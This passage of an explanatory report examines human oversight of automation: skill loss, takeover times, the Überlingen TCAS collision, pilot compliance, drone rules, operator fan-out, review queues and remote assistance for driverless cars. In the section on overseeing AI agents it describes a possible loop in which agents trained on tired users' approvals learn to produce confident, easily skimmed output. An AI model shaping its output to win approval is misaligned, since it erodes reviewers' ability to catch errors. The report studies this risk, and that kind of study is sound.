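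The meta-analysis gives designers little help in estimating the size of this effect. Onnasch and colleagues summarised results by statistical significance, which shows whether there was an effect but not how large it was. Student volunteers in short sessions also may not resemble professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the pattern among licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and didn't find it (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Professional teams may have ways of staying informed that a student working alone lacks. The effect is real in the laboratory, but designers shouldn't assume it will be equally strong in every control room.

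### Taking over within seconds

The most detailed measurements of how long people take to resume control come from automated driving. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a motorway simulator to take over when nothing urgent was happening. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and were generally slower if they had been reading. A system designed for the typical driver would give the slowest drivers far too little time.

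*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, in which drivers needed just under three seconds on average to take over from the automation. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, but more slowly when they were holding a device or looking at another task.

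Drivers can have their hands on the wheel before they have full control. *Transition to Manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off. A takeover time of three seconds may therefore be enough for braking but not for a difficult manoeuvre.

In most of these experiments, the car signals the driver to take over. In March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system gave almost no warning before it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to intervene if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the final seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

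| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected Herzberg but didn't classify her as a pedestrian |
| 1.2 seconds | The system recognised that a collision was imminent, which started a programmed one-second delay |
| About 1 second | The operator looked back at the road |
| 0.2 seconds | The system sounded a warning and began to slow the car |

Between the first two events, the system kept reclassifying Herzberg and failed to predict her path. Uber had added the delay to prevent sudden braking for false alarms.

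The operator had been looking at her phone. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. An operator who relied on the warning would have had 0.2 seconds, too little time for any driver to respond. Whenever she looked away from the road, human-on-the-loop supervision became, in practice, fully automated control.

The board named the operator's distraction in the probable cause, but it also called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and criticised Uber for doing too little about it. The company had cut the crew from two operators to one some months before the crash, and its managers could review recordings of operators' behaviour but rarely did. One crash isn't enough to tell how often supervisors stop watching, but it is a reason for a safety case not to assume they never will.

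### Losing skill over months

Airline pilots are the best-studied case of skill loss because many of them fly almost entirely on autopilot. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer flights a month and so get fewer chances to land by hand, followed the correct path less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience. The pilots weren't assigned to long-haul or short-haul fleets at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

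Supervising automation may weaken pilots' hand-flying less than the thinking that goes with it. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even among those who said they were out of practice. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. This partly contradicts Bainbridge on manual skill but supports her on knowledge. With only 16 pilots, the study could easily have missed the smaller losses of precision that Haslbeck and Hoermann found.

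*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for similar losses among doctors. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI system that highlights possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The study measured how often 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in the three months before and the three months after the introduction. Once the system was in place, the examination date determined whether the doctor used it.

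| Period | AI in use | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. If the fall reflects lost skill, three months were enough to make experienced specialists miss growths they would previously have found.

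The study can't establish that using AI reduced the endoscopists' skill, because it compares different patients at different times. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients could have differed in other ways. The centres also did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795, so the endoscopists may have been more rushed or tired. Detection in AI-assisted examinations was about 3 percentage points lower than detection before the system was introduced, when it should have been higher if the system helps doctors and nothing else changed. Lost skill could explain that only if doctors had declined so much that they did worse even with the system's help. A busier clinic or a different mix of patients could lower detection both with and without AI.

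A stronger study would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI for several months, then test both groups without it. Until someone runs one, the Polish result is a good reason to monitor unaided performance, but it is weak evidence of how much skill endoscopists lose by using AI.

### Does overseeing AI agents degrade the overseer?

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's reasoning to agents. They argue that people who approve an agent's work stop practising the work themselves, understand less of it, and so become less able to judge the next request. They also describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge didn't consider. Developers may train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve output that sounds confident and is easy to skim. The next version may then produce more output like this, which makes careful review even less likely.

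The evidence about agents themselves is much narrower than the claim, consisting mainly of two 2026 studies of programmers and some personal accounts. In an interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. A study by Catalan, Dizon and colleagues examined how closely software engineers engage with coding agents. Mitchell and colleagues take both studies as early signs that quick, habitual judgment dominates. In the personal accounts, programmers describe supervising agents as stultifying. All of this suggests shallow engagement, but none of it measures anyone's ability before and after months of oversight, and a developer who skims a plan may still be able to read the code.

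Mitchell and colleagues take the rest of their evidence from other technologies. The endoscopy study is about image recognition, and the work on boredom is about people supervising several unmanned vehicles. They also cite *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025), which found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. But we can't tell from brain activity during an easier task whether people have lost an ability, and essay writers are using AI rather than overseeing it. Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop as potential and don't measure it.

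In a randomised experiment reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar Python library, some with an AI coding assistant and some without. Those with AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Bainbridge worried that later generations of operators would have this problem, failing to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had. However, the experiment covered a single short session and didn't involve overseeing an agent.

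Mitchell and colleagues anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while following a multi-step plan. This difference makes adaptation harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

The recommendation is easier to defend than the slogan that "oversight degrades the overseer". Bainbridge's mechanism doesn't depend on the kind of machine, and a company that waits for proof may have few people left who can do the work unaided. It could at least check whether its own staff are losing that ability by asking developers to find errors without an agent's help, once now and once in six months.

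### Which remedies work?

A remedy can backfire in the same way as automation. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea to the field's other standard solutions, including training and procedures. Bainbridge had already noted that employers train operators to follow written instructions, then rely on them to think for themselves when the instructions don't cover the situation.

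Manual practice has the best support. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested a version of this in a flight simulation. People who took over the monitored task for ten minutes in the middle of a session noticed more of the automation's failures after it resumed. This shows that manual practice improves attention within a session. The evidence that it maintains skill over months is mostly correlational, as in the comparison of long-haul and short-haul pilots. No comparable trial seems to exist for people who oversee agents, but having programmers write some of their code by hand is an easy precaution.

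The case for rotation is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. But a break may restore attention better than a change of task does. In *Rest Is Best*, Helton and Russell (2015) found that people detected more signals after resting than after switching to another task. Rotation can preserve a skill only if people spend part of the time using it, so moving a reviewer from one approval queue to another won't help.

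Simulators let people practise dangerous failures safely, and a simple one can teach how a process normally behaves. Bainbridge warned that practising fast reactions requires a realistic simulator, and that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of. Predictable exercises also teach less than they seem to. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, gave 18 pilots emergencies they had practised many times. The pilots responded well when the emergencies came in the familiar form, but more slowly and less consistently when they came as a surprise. Landman and colleagues (2018), in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, found that pilots trained on varied, unpredictable scenarios handled a surprise better than those trained on predictable ones. The study tested only 20 pilots, but its result suggests that training should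 vary the failures and introduce them without warning.

Teaching people about the automation may help too. Casner (2019), discussing what to tell drivers, recalls that cockpit automation prevented many familiar kinds of crash but caused new ones. Casner credits a concerted effort to educate pilots with much of the later improvement. Aircraft, procedures and air traffic control also changed over those decades, so this history doesn't show how much of the improvement came from education.

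Keeping people active in decisions addresses the cause that Endsley and Kiris identified, but its effect depends on what the person does. Kaber and Endsley count observing a computer's actions and accepting or rejecting them as passive processing, and most approval prompts involve nothing more. Involving people more deeply can also worsen performance. In the experiment with the moving targets, people performed worse when they generated strategies with the computer than when they did so alone. Bainbridge cited a study in which computer help lowered performance because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. It may be better to give the person a complete part of the task, such as writing the tests for an agent's code, instead of a share in every step.

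Bainbridge didn't think a person, however well trained, could help with failures that unfold within seconds and without warning. A process that can fail this way needs a reliable automatic response. She concluded that engineers shouldn't build the process if they can't provide that response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

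## Who should decide when machines must coordinate in seconds?

When two machines have only seconds to avoid each other, both need to follow the same rule. A person who overrides one of them can cause the collision the rule would have prevented. Aviation has long faced this problem. Two airliners on a collision course may have half a minute left, and the safe move for each crew depends on what the other does.

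### How TCAS coordinates two aircraft

Airliners carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, as a last resort when air traffic controllers fail to keep aircraft apart. The US Congress made it compulsory after a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California. A booklet from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains how it works.

TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, and from the replies it tracks each one's distance, direction and altitude. It then estimates the time left until the closest approach:

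time = distance ÷ closing speed

Two aircraft 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots would meet in 40 seconds. The collision avoidance system TCAS calculates this time and a similar one for altitude, and normally alerts the pilots only when both fall below a threshold. Fixed minimum distances cover aircraft that approach each other too slowly to trigger the time test.

The first alert, a traffic advisory, prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft without leaving their assigned path. The second, a resolution advisory, is an instruction to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. Alerting earlier gives more protection but also causes more unnecessary alerts, so the time thresholds vary with altitude.

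| Altitude (feet) | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Vertical separation sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 | 25 seconds | 15 seconds | 300 feet |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 seconds | 20 seconds | 300 feet |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 seconds | 25 seconds | 350 feet |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 seconds | 30 seconds | 400 feet |
| 20,000–42,000 | 48 seconds | 35 seconds | 600 feet |

TCAS chooses a direction by projecting the other aircraft's path and comparing the separation that a climb and a descent would produce. It selects a direction that doesn't cross the other aircraft's altitude if that gives enough separation. It then selects the gentlest manoeuvre that achieves the separation in the last column.

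If both aircraft have TCAS II, their computers must also choose opposite directions. Once one computer chooses to climb, it transmits a message every second that restricts the other to downward advisories. Usually one aircraft detects the threat slightly earlier, so its choice stands. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder identification number reverses its choice. That number is unrelated to which aircraft is better placed to climb, but the tie-break works because both computers apply it and get the same answer.

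TCAS assumes that the pilot will start the manoeuvre within 5 seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. If a later advisory strengthens or reverses the first, it assumes a response within 2.5 seconds. If the first advisory comes 35 seconds before the closest approach, an aircraft in level flight that responds as assumed will have climbed or descended about 710 feet by then. Each further second of delay reduces that distance by 25 feet. Two aircraft that start at the same altitude pass about 1,420 feet apart vertically if both crews comply, but with no vertical separation if one crew complies and the other moves in the same direction at the same rate.

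TCAS II is a human-in-the-loop system on most aircraft by the silence test, because if the pilots do nothing, the aircraft keeps flying towards the other one. But the exchange between the computers is fully automated, and in effect it commits each crew to a direction before the pilots have agreed to it.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft was flying to Brussels with two pilots. Both had TCAS and were at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, under the same controller in Zurich. The German accident investigators' report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

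| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS gives a traffic advisory | TCAS gives a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller begins an instruction to descend quickly | |
| 36 | The crew begins to descend as TCAS advises a climb | TCAS advises a descent |
| 34 | | The crew begins to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledges it | |
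| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew tells the controller about the TCAS descent |
| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, had worked as designed, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the air traffic controller.

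The Tupolev's crew noticed that the TCAS advisory conflicted with the controller's instruction. Three seconds after the first advisory, a copilot who was sitting behind the others and had no official duties on the flight pointed out that it called for a climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The copilot asked, "Descend?", and then the controller interrupted them with his second instruction. The navigator remarked that the other aircraft was going to pass beneath them, yet the crew kept descending.

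Each crew's choice made sense on its own. The controller was responsible for keeping aircraft apart, and he had given a clear order before TCAS issued an instruction. Each aircraft descended about 1,100 feet, so if either had stayed level, they would have been separated vertically by roughly that distance. The controller gave his last descent instruction 16 seconds before the Boeing's crew reported their TCAS instruction.

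BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew manoeuvred against the TCAS advisory. BFU also found that the Swiss air navigation company had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested. The rules for using TCAS, from international standards down to airlines' own procedures, were incomplete and partly contradictory, which left the crew to decide within seconds whether to follow TCAS or the controller.

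### Who has authority now?

After the collision, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, made explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. OPSGROUP, an organisation for flight crews and operators, paraphrases the current rule as making an exception for more serious dangers, such as terrain or a stall.

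FAA guidance also puts the advisory above the controller's instruction. It allows pilots to decline an advisory if following it would endanger the flight, or if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and can keep clear. Pilots who decline take responsibility for separation. The guidance separately tells them never to manoeuvre against the advisory. A crew told to climb gives up some separation by staying level, but by descending it may enter the space that TCAS has assigned to the other aircraft.

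The second exception carries some risk, because a pilot who sees another aircraft can't tell from that what its crew is about to do. The Tupolev's commander reported the Boeing in sight about a minute before the collision.

Engineers also changed the software. TCAS could already reverse an advisory between two equipped aircraft, but it worked badly when the aircraft were close together in altitude and both climbing or both descending, with only one crew following its advisory. Regulators and industry approved the standard for version 7.1 in 2008. This version recognises that situation and can reverse the advisories. It also replaced the spoken instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", because some pilots had responded to the old wording by climbing or descending faster. In making both changes, engineers accepted that some crews will do the wrong thing despite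 the rule.

### How often do pilots comply?

Pilots often follow resolution advisories too slowly or too weakly, but estimates of how often depend heavily on how compliance is defined. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) analysed 12 months of radar data for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe. They examined 1,176 first advisories in the busy airspace of western and central Europe, each lasting at least 8 seconds.

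The first method checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed. The second allows for the pilot's 5-second reaction time and for how fast the aircraft can change its vertical speed. If an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet per minute when TCAS advises a climb, a pilot who responds exactly as TCAS assumes will be climbing at only about 450 feet per minute after 8 seconds. That response counts as a failure under the first method but as compliance under the second.

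| Time after the advisory | Correct, first method | Correct, second method | Right direction but too weak, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 37.9% | 55.0% | 31.4% |
| 12 seconds | 55.1% | 53.7% | 28.4% |

Correct compliance was lower for advisories to climb or descend, never exceeding 33% by either method. Under the second method, about 40% of pilots responded weakly and about 5% went the wrong way.

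An earlier edition of the study had a more alarming result, with pilots following 38% of advisories correctly and moving in the opposite direction in 34%. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international federations of pilots and controllers (IFALPA and IFATCA), repeated these figures. Michalski and Drozdowski now think the stricter method may overcount opposite responses. Radar updates only every 4 seconds and estimates vertical speed imperfectly, so they recommend checking the results against the aircraft's own recordings.

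The data also can't show why a pilot didn't comply. Some may have had the other aircraft in sight, which FAA guidance accepts as a reason not to follow an advisory. Others may have lacked practice. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Survey* found that only around 30% of training covered the rarer advisories that require crossing the other aircraft's altitude. About 5% of pilots involved in a failure to follow an advisory reported no TCAS training in the previous five years.

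Even crews that obey may take longer than TCAS is designed for. The Boeing's crew at Überlingen switched off the autopilot about 2 seconds after the advisory, well within the limit, but took another 12 seconds to reach a descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute. The total was about 14 seconds, compared with the roughly 8 seconds assumed in the design.

### Why a sensible override can be unsafe

Suppose TCAS has sent two aircraft in opposite directions, and each crew independently does the opposite of its advisory with probability q. The chance that they end up moving in the same direction is

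2q(1 − q)

The result is 9.5% when q is 5%, roughly the rate for climb and descend advisories under the second method, and about 45% when q is 34%. Most of these encounters wouldn't end in a collision, since the aircraft might still pass to one side of each other. The calculation applies only when both aircraft receive advisories, which happened in 172 of the 1,084 encounters that Michalski and Drozdowski recorded.

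If both crews disobey, the aircraft still move apart and may be about as safe as if both had obeyed. The danger comes when only one crew disobeys. This differs from the reviews discussed earlier, where a person improves the outcome by being right more often than the machine. Here, a pilot can have a good reason to descend and still make things worse, because the other crew expects a climb and its computer's instructions assume one.

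An override is therefore safer if the other party can predict it or learns of it in time to adjust. Designers can allow only overrides that leave the other party's plan intact, such as staying level, or have the machine announce the change. Version 7.1 comes close to announcing it: when it detects a contrary movement, it issues new advisories, but the other crew then has to respond within 2.5 seconds.

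### Should the aircraft fly the manoeuvre itself?

Airbus equipped its A380 and A350 to fly the climb or descent automatically. According to 50 Sky Shades, an aviation news site, it did so partly because it feared pilots would respond too slowly or incorrectly. The pilots can still disconnect the autopilot, so this is human-on-the-loop control.

The case for automatic execution is strong. TCAS allows 5 seconds for a pilot to start responding, and an autopilot that started at once would gain about 125 feet of vertical separation. Automatic execution would also reduce the number of responses that are too weak or in the wrong direction, and each aircraft would move more as the other's computer predicts. Pilots have little to add to most decisions, because neither crew takes part in the exchange that determines which direction each aircraft goes.

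The main argument for leaving the manoeuvre to pilots is that they may have information TCAS lacks. TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it depends on the other aircraft reporting its altitude accurately. It handles some other dangers with fixed rules. For example, it gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet, and terrain warnings take priority over its own. But designers can't anticipate every case. Pilots approaching parallel runways sometimes switch off resolution advisories because they can see the neighbouring aircraft and expect unnecessary alerts.

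FAA safety studies estimated that TCAS would cut near mid-air collisions by more than 90% but cause a few that wouldn't otherwise happen. An alert pilot might prevent some of those, but leaving the decision to pilots would be safer overall only if they caught the machine's rare mistakes much more reliably than they made their own. The compliance figures give little reason to expect that. Automatic execution that pilots can disconnect looks like the better default, although EUROCONTROL's study doesn't compare aircraft with and without it.

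Automatic manoeuvres also work only if the system is switched on. In a 14-day sample of 122,068 airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 on which TCAS was set to give traffic advisories only. They believe most of these cases occurred because the crew had selected the wrong mode. On another 1,715 flights, TCAS was out of service, off or absent. Other aircraft can still avoid the aircraft on these flights, but the direction each takes is not coordinated.

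### How ACAS X chooses its advice

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II, replaces much of that system's hand-written logic with a table of numerical penalties that engineers calculate in advance. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the method.

The engineers first assign a very high cost to a near-collision and much smaller ones to disturbing the pilots with an advisory, strengthening it or reversing it. They also build a model of how aircraft are likely to move over the next second. A computer then works backwards from the closest approach. For each combination of altitude difference, vertical speeds, time remaining and current advisory, it calculates

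cost of an option = its immediate cost + average cost of the best choices afterwards

In flight, the system estimates the current situation, allows for uncertainty in its sensors, and selects the option with the lowest average cost.

Suppose the system assigns a penalty of 1 to a near-collision and 0.01 to an advisory. If the chance of a near-collision is 2% without an advisory and 0.1% with one, the expected penalty is 0.02 without the advisory and 0.011 with it, so the system issues it. If the chance without an advisory is only 0.5%, the expected penalty of staying silent is 0.005, which is less than the penalty for the advisory alone, so the system waits.

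The model can include pilots who respond late or not at all, so the advice can suit the way people fly. People still exercise judgement, but earlier, when engineers choose the costs and test the resulting behaviour in simulated encounters. The costs act as the declared goal, and a badly chosen one could produce too many alerts or too few. ACAS X aircraft still exchange their chosen direction with other aircraft, because the lowest-cost move for one is safe only if the other doesn't make the same move.

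### Approval that is only nominal

Obeying the machine isn't always the better choice when time is short. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. In March it hit a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait, killing both crew members, and in April it hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the crew believed it was heading for them. The Tornado did not reply to an electronic request for identification, and the crew fired in self-defence. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the classification criteria were too broad for the threats in Iraq and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, and the crew's training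 had emphasised reacting quickly and trusting the system.

The crew had the authority to hold fire, but almost everything they knew about the target came from the system that had misclassified it. With so little time and no independent picture of the airspace, their approval added hardly any protection. A US Defense Science Board task force (2005) described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic and called for more operator involvement.

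The friendly-fire cases also involved a failure of coordination. The Tornado's pilot and navigator were relying on an identification signal that the battery never received, and they had no reason to expect an attack. But a false alarm can do far more harm here than with TCAS. According to FAA guidance, following an advisory should typically take an aircraft no more than 300 to 500 feet from its assigned altitude, so obeying an unnecessary one does little harm. A missile launch is irreversible, and hesitating when a real missile is coming could kill the crew on the ground. A working link to other radars and headquarters might have solved this problem, but having operators respond faster would not have.

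### Settling drone conflicts before take-off

Drone traffic management avoids much of the time pressure by resolving conflicts before takeoff. Each operator declares which blocks of airspace a drone will use and when. Software compares the operators' declarations, and if two overlap in both space and time, one operator changes its drone's route or departure time.

Suppose one drone company reserves a corridor over a river from 10:00 to 10:05, and another asks to use it from 10:03 to 10:08. The software finds the overlap, and the second drone leaves three minutes later than planned. Even if both companies fully automate their planning, a person still has time to step in if, say, the second drone is carrying blood to a hospital.

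As with plan approval for AI agents, an early agreement helps only if the machine keeps to it. Wind can push a drone out of its volume, and an emergency can force it to land elsewhere. The scheme also can't plan around an aircraft whose pilot hasn't declared anything, so drones still need a way to detect and avoid other aircraft in flight.

In the US, drone operators have needed case-by-case permission to fly beyond their own sight. A rule called Part 108, which the FAA proposed in August 2025, would make such flights routine and also cover traffic management services. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026), the final version has been under White House regulatory review since 10 July 2026, and the legal deadline for issuing it is 7 December. In FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* (2026), the Department of Transportation's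 chief of staff indicated that the final rule will closely resemble what is already public.

Under the proposal, people would supervise flights rather than fly them by hand. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the whole operation, and flight coordinators would oversee the flights and intervene when necessary. The next section covers how many flights one person can oversee.

The most disputed part of the drone rule concerns the pilots of other aircraft. Ray (2026), in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*, explains that drones would normally have right of way over crewed aircraft. But a drone would have to yield over the most densely populated areas, or if the crewed aircraft was broadcasting its position, taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, or flying in the controlled airspace around busier airports.

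This makes some sense as a coordination rule, because a drone can more easily avoid an aircraft that broadcasts its position. But it requires some pilots to yield to small drones they may not be able to see in time. If the drone can't detect the aircraft either, neither can avoid a collision. Commenters also objected that different rules in different places would confuse people. AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* (2026) reports that more than half of the original comments addressed right of way. The FAA reopened the consultation in January to ask about devices that would make more aircraft detectable.

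### When people coordinate better

People coordinate better than machines when they have minutes to spare and must do more than avoid one collision. A controller can look at a whole sector and delay one flight to make room for another with a medical emergency, while TCAS considers only nearby aircraft and their vertical movement. In early use, TCAS often moved aircraft much further than the 300 feet its designers expected, which disrupted controllers' plans for surrounding traffic. People can also work around missing or broken equipment, for example by radioing a crew to warn them about an aircraft without a working transponder.

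Even at Überlingen, the best solution would have been for the controller to move either aircraft a few minutes earlier, leaving TCAS nothing to resolve. In the last minute, speech was too slow. The controller's first instruction to descend took almost 8 seconds to say, while the two computers could exchange planned maneuvers every second.

The two methods need a clear handover. Under FAA rules, once an aircraft begins to follow a resolution advisory, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other traffic. The controller becomes responsible again when the aircraft is back at its assigned altitude, or when the controller sees that normal separation exists again and the crew has reported the manoeuvre complete or carried out a new clearance. In the meantime, a controller who knows about the advisory must not give the crew a conflicting instruction, but may learn of it only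 when the crew has time to report it.

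## How many systems can one person oversee?

One person can oversee many machines if each of them runs alone for much longer than the person takes to help it. But this works only while the machines need help at different times. In an emergency they may all need it at once, and then most of them have to wait.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of machines that one operator can manage at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction effort (IE) is roughly how long the operator needs to get it going again. The formula is

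fan-out = (NT + IE) ÷ IE

Suppose a warehouse robot runs for 9 minutes before it gets stuck, and an operator needs 1 minute to free it. Each robot needs the operator for 1 minute in every 10, so the fan-out, the number of robots one operator can handle, is 10. A driver can hardly look away from the road, so for an ordinary car the neglect time (NT), how long it can run without attention, is close to zero and the fan-out is 1.

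In that minute, the operator has to choose which robot to help, work out what has happened to it, plan a solution and give the command. Olsen and Goodrich expect the first two steps to take longer as the number of robots grows, so someone who could manage ten in theory will probably manage fewer in practice.

Olsen and Wood tested a similar formula in *Fan-out* (2004) by having people race to find ten targets in a simulated maze. They gave each person 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and measured how many were moving on average.

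| Type of robot | Robots active, 35% obstacles | Robots active, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a path around nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 |

All three types had the same controls, and the calculated effort per intervention was about the same for each, as expected from the formula. Smarter robots raised fan-out because they worked for longer after each command. Higher speed lowered it because the robots reached the next obstacle sooner, and doubling the speed of the simplest type cut its fan-out from 2.54 to 1.21. These robots never crashed, so people could trust them more than they could trust real ones.

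The formula also assumes that no two robots need help at the same time. If three of the warehouse robots stop at the same moment, the first gets help immediately, the second waits one minute and the third waits two. If all ten stop together, the average wait is 4.5 minutes and the last robot waits 9.

When Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added waiting time to a model of drone operators in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, the number of drones that one person could manage fell by up to 67%, enough to reduce a capacity of 10 drones to about 3. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009) explain in their lecture slides on the study, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV’s*, that a drone may wait while the operator solves its problem or deals with other drones. It may also wait because the operator hasn't yet responded to a new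 situation. Cummings and Mitchell found that this loss of awareness caused most of the delay. Waiting reduced capacity by 36% even in a highly automated system that needed the operator only for exceptions.

### The review queue

Approval requests form a queue in the same way. If a reviewer can clear μ requests an hour and λ arrive, the mean time from sending a request to getting an answer is

1 ÷ (μ − λ) hours

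A reviewer who clears 30 requests an hour spends two minutes on each. If 20 requests arrive an hour, each takes six minutes on average, including four in the queue. If 29 arrive, a 45% increase, the average time rises tenfold to an hour.

In the first case the reviewer is idle for a third of the time, which keeps the queue short, so filling that time with more work would lengthen the delay. Sharing a queue shortens it. If two such reviewers have separate queues, each receiving 20 requests an hour, a request takes 6 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes if they share a queue of 40 an hour. If requests arrive faster than the reviewers can clear them, the delay keeps growing.

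The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate and that review times vary at random. The first assumption fails in emergencies, because one event can trigger many requests. Suppose a network fault makes 30 agents each send a request in the same minute to a reviewer who normally gets 20 an hour. The last of the 30 waits about an hour. Ordinary requests keep arriving, so she reduces the backlog by only 10 an hour and needs about three hours to clear it. If she tires or hurries, she will also miss more errors.

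### Remote advice and remote driving

Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the US, had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per person. If each request took 30 seconds, a fan-out of 43 would require each car to run for 21 minutes between requests. The time needed is probably shorter, since some cars will be parked at any given time.

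One person can cover so many cars because the staff give advice and don't normally drive. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes over a network link. This takes constant attention, so each car needs its own driver, and a delay in the link can cause a crash. In remote advice, the car requests advice but continues to control its own movement. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that staff can mark a lane as closed, request that the car use a particular lane or propose a path, which the car's software then evaluates. If the advice is delayed, the car stands still, which is usually less dangerous than braking late.

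The distinction is less clear than it sounds. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), a special US team that handles crashes could move a stopped car remotely. Philip Koopman, a driverless car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, also doubts that the distinction settles who is driving. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he points out that a car can be "in charge" of driving while a person performs part of it. That would raise questions about the person's licence and liability.

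The software's ability to reject bad advice may not be a reliable safeguard. All seven companies that Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the senator's report notes that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this. Network delays differed between companies, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that each company appears to decide for itself how much delay is safe.

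### The San Francisco power cut

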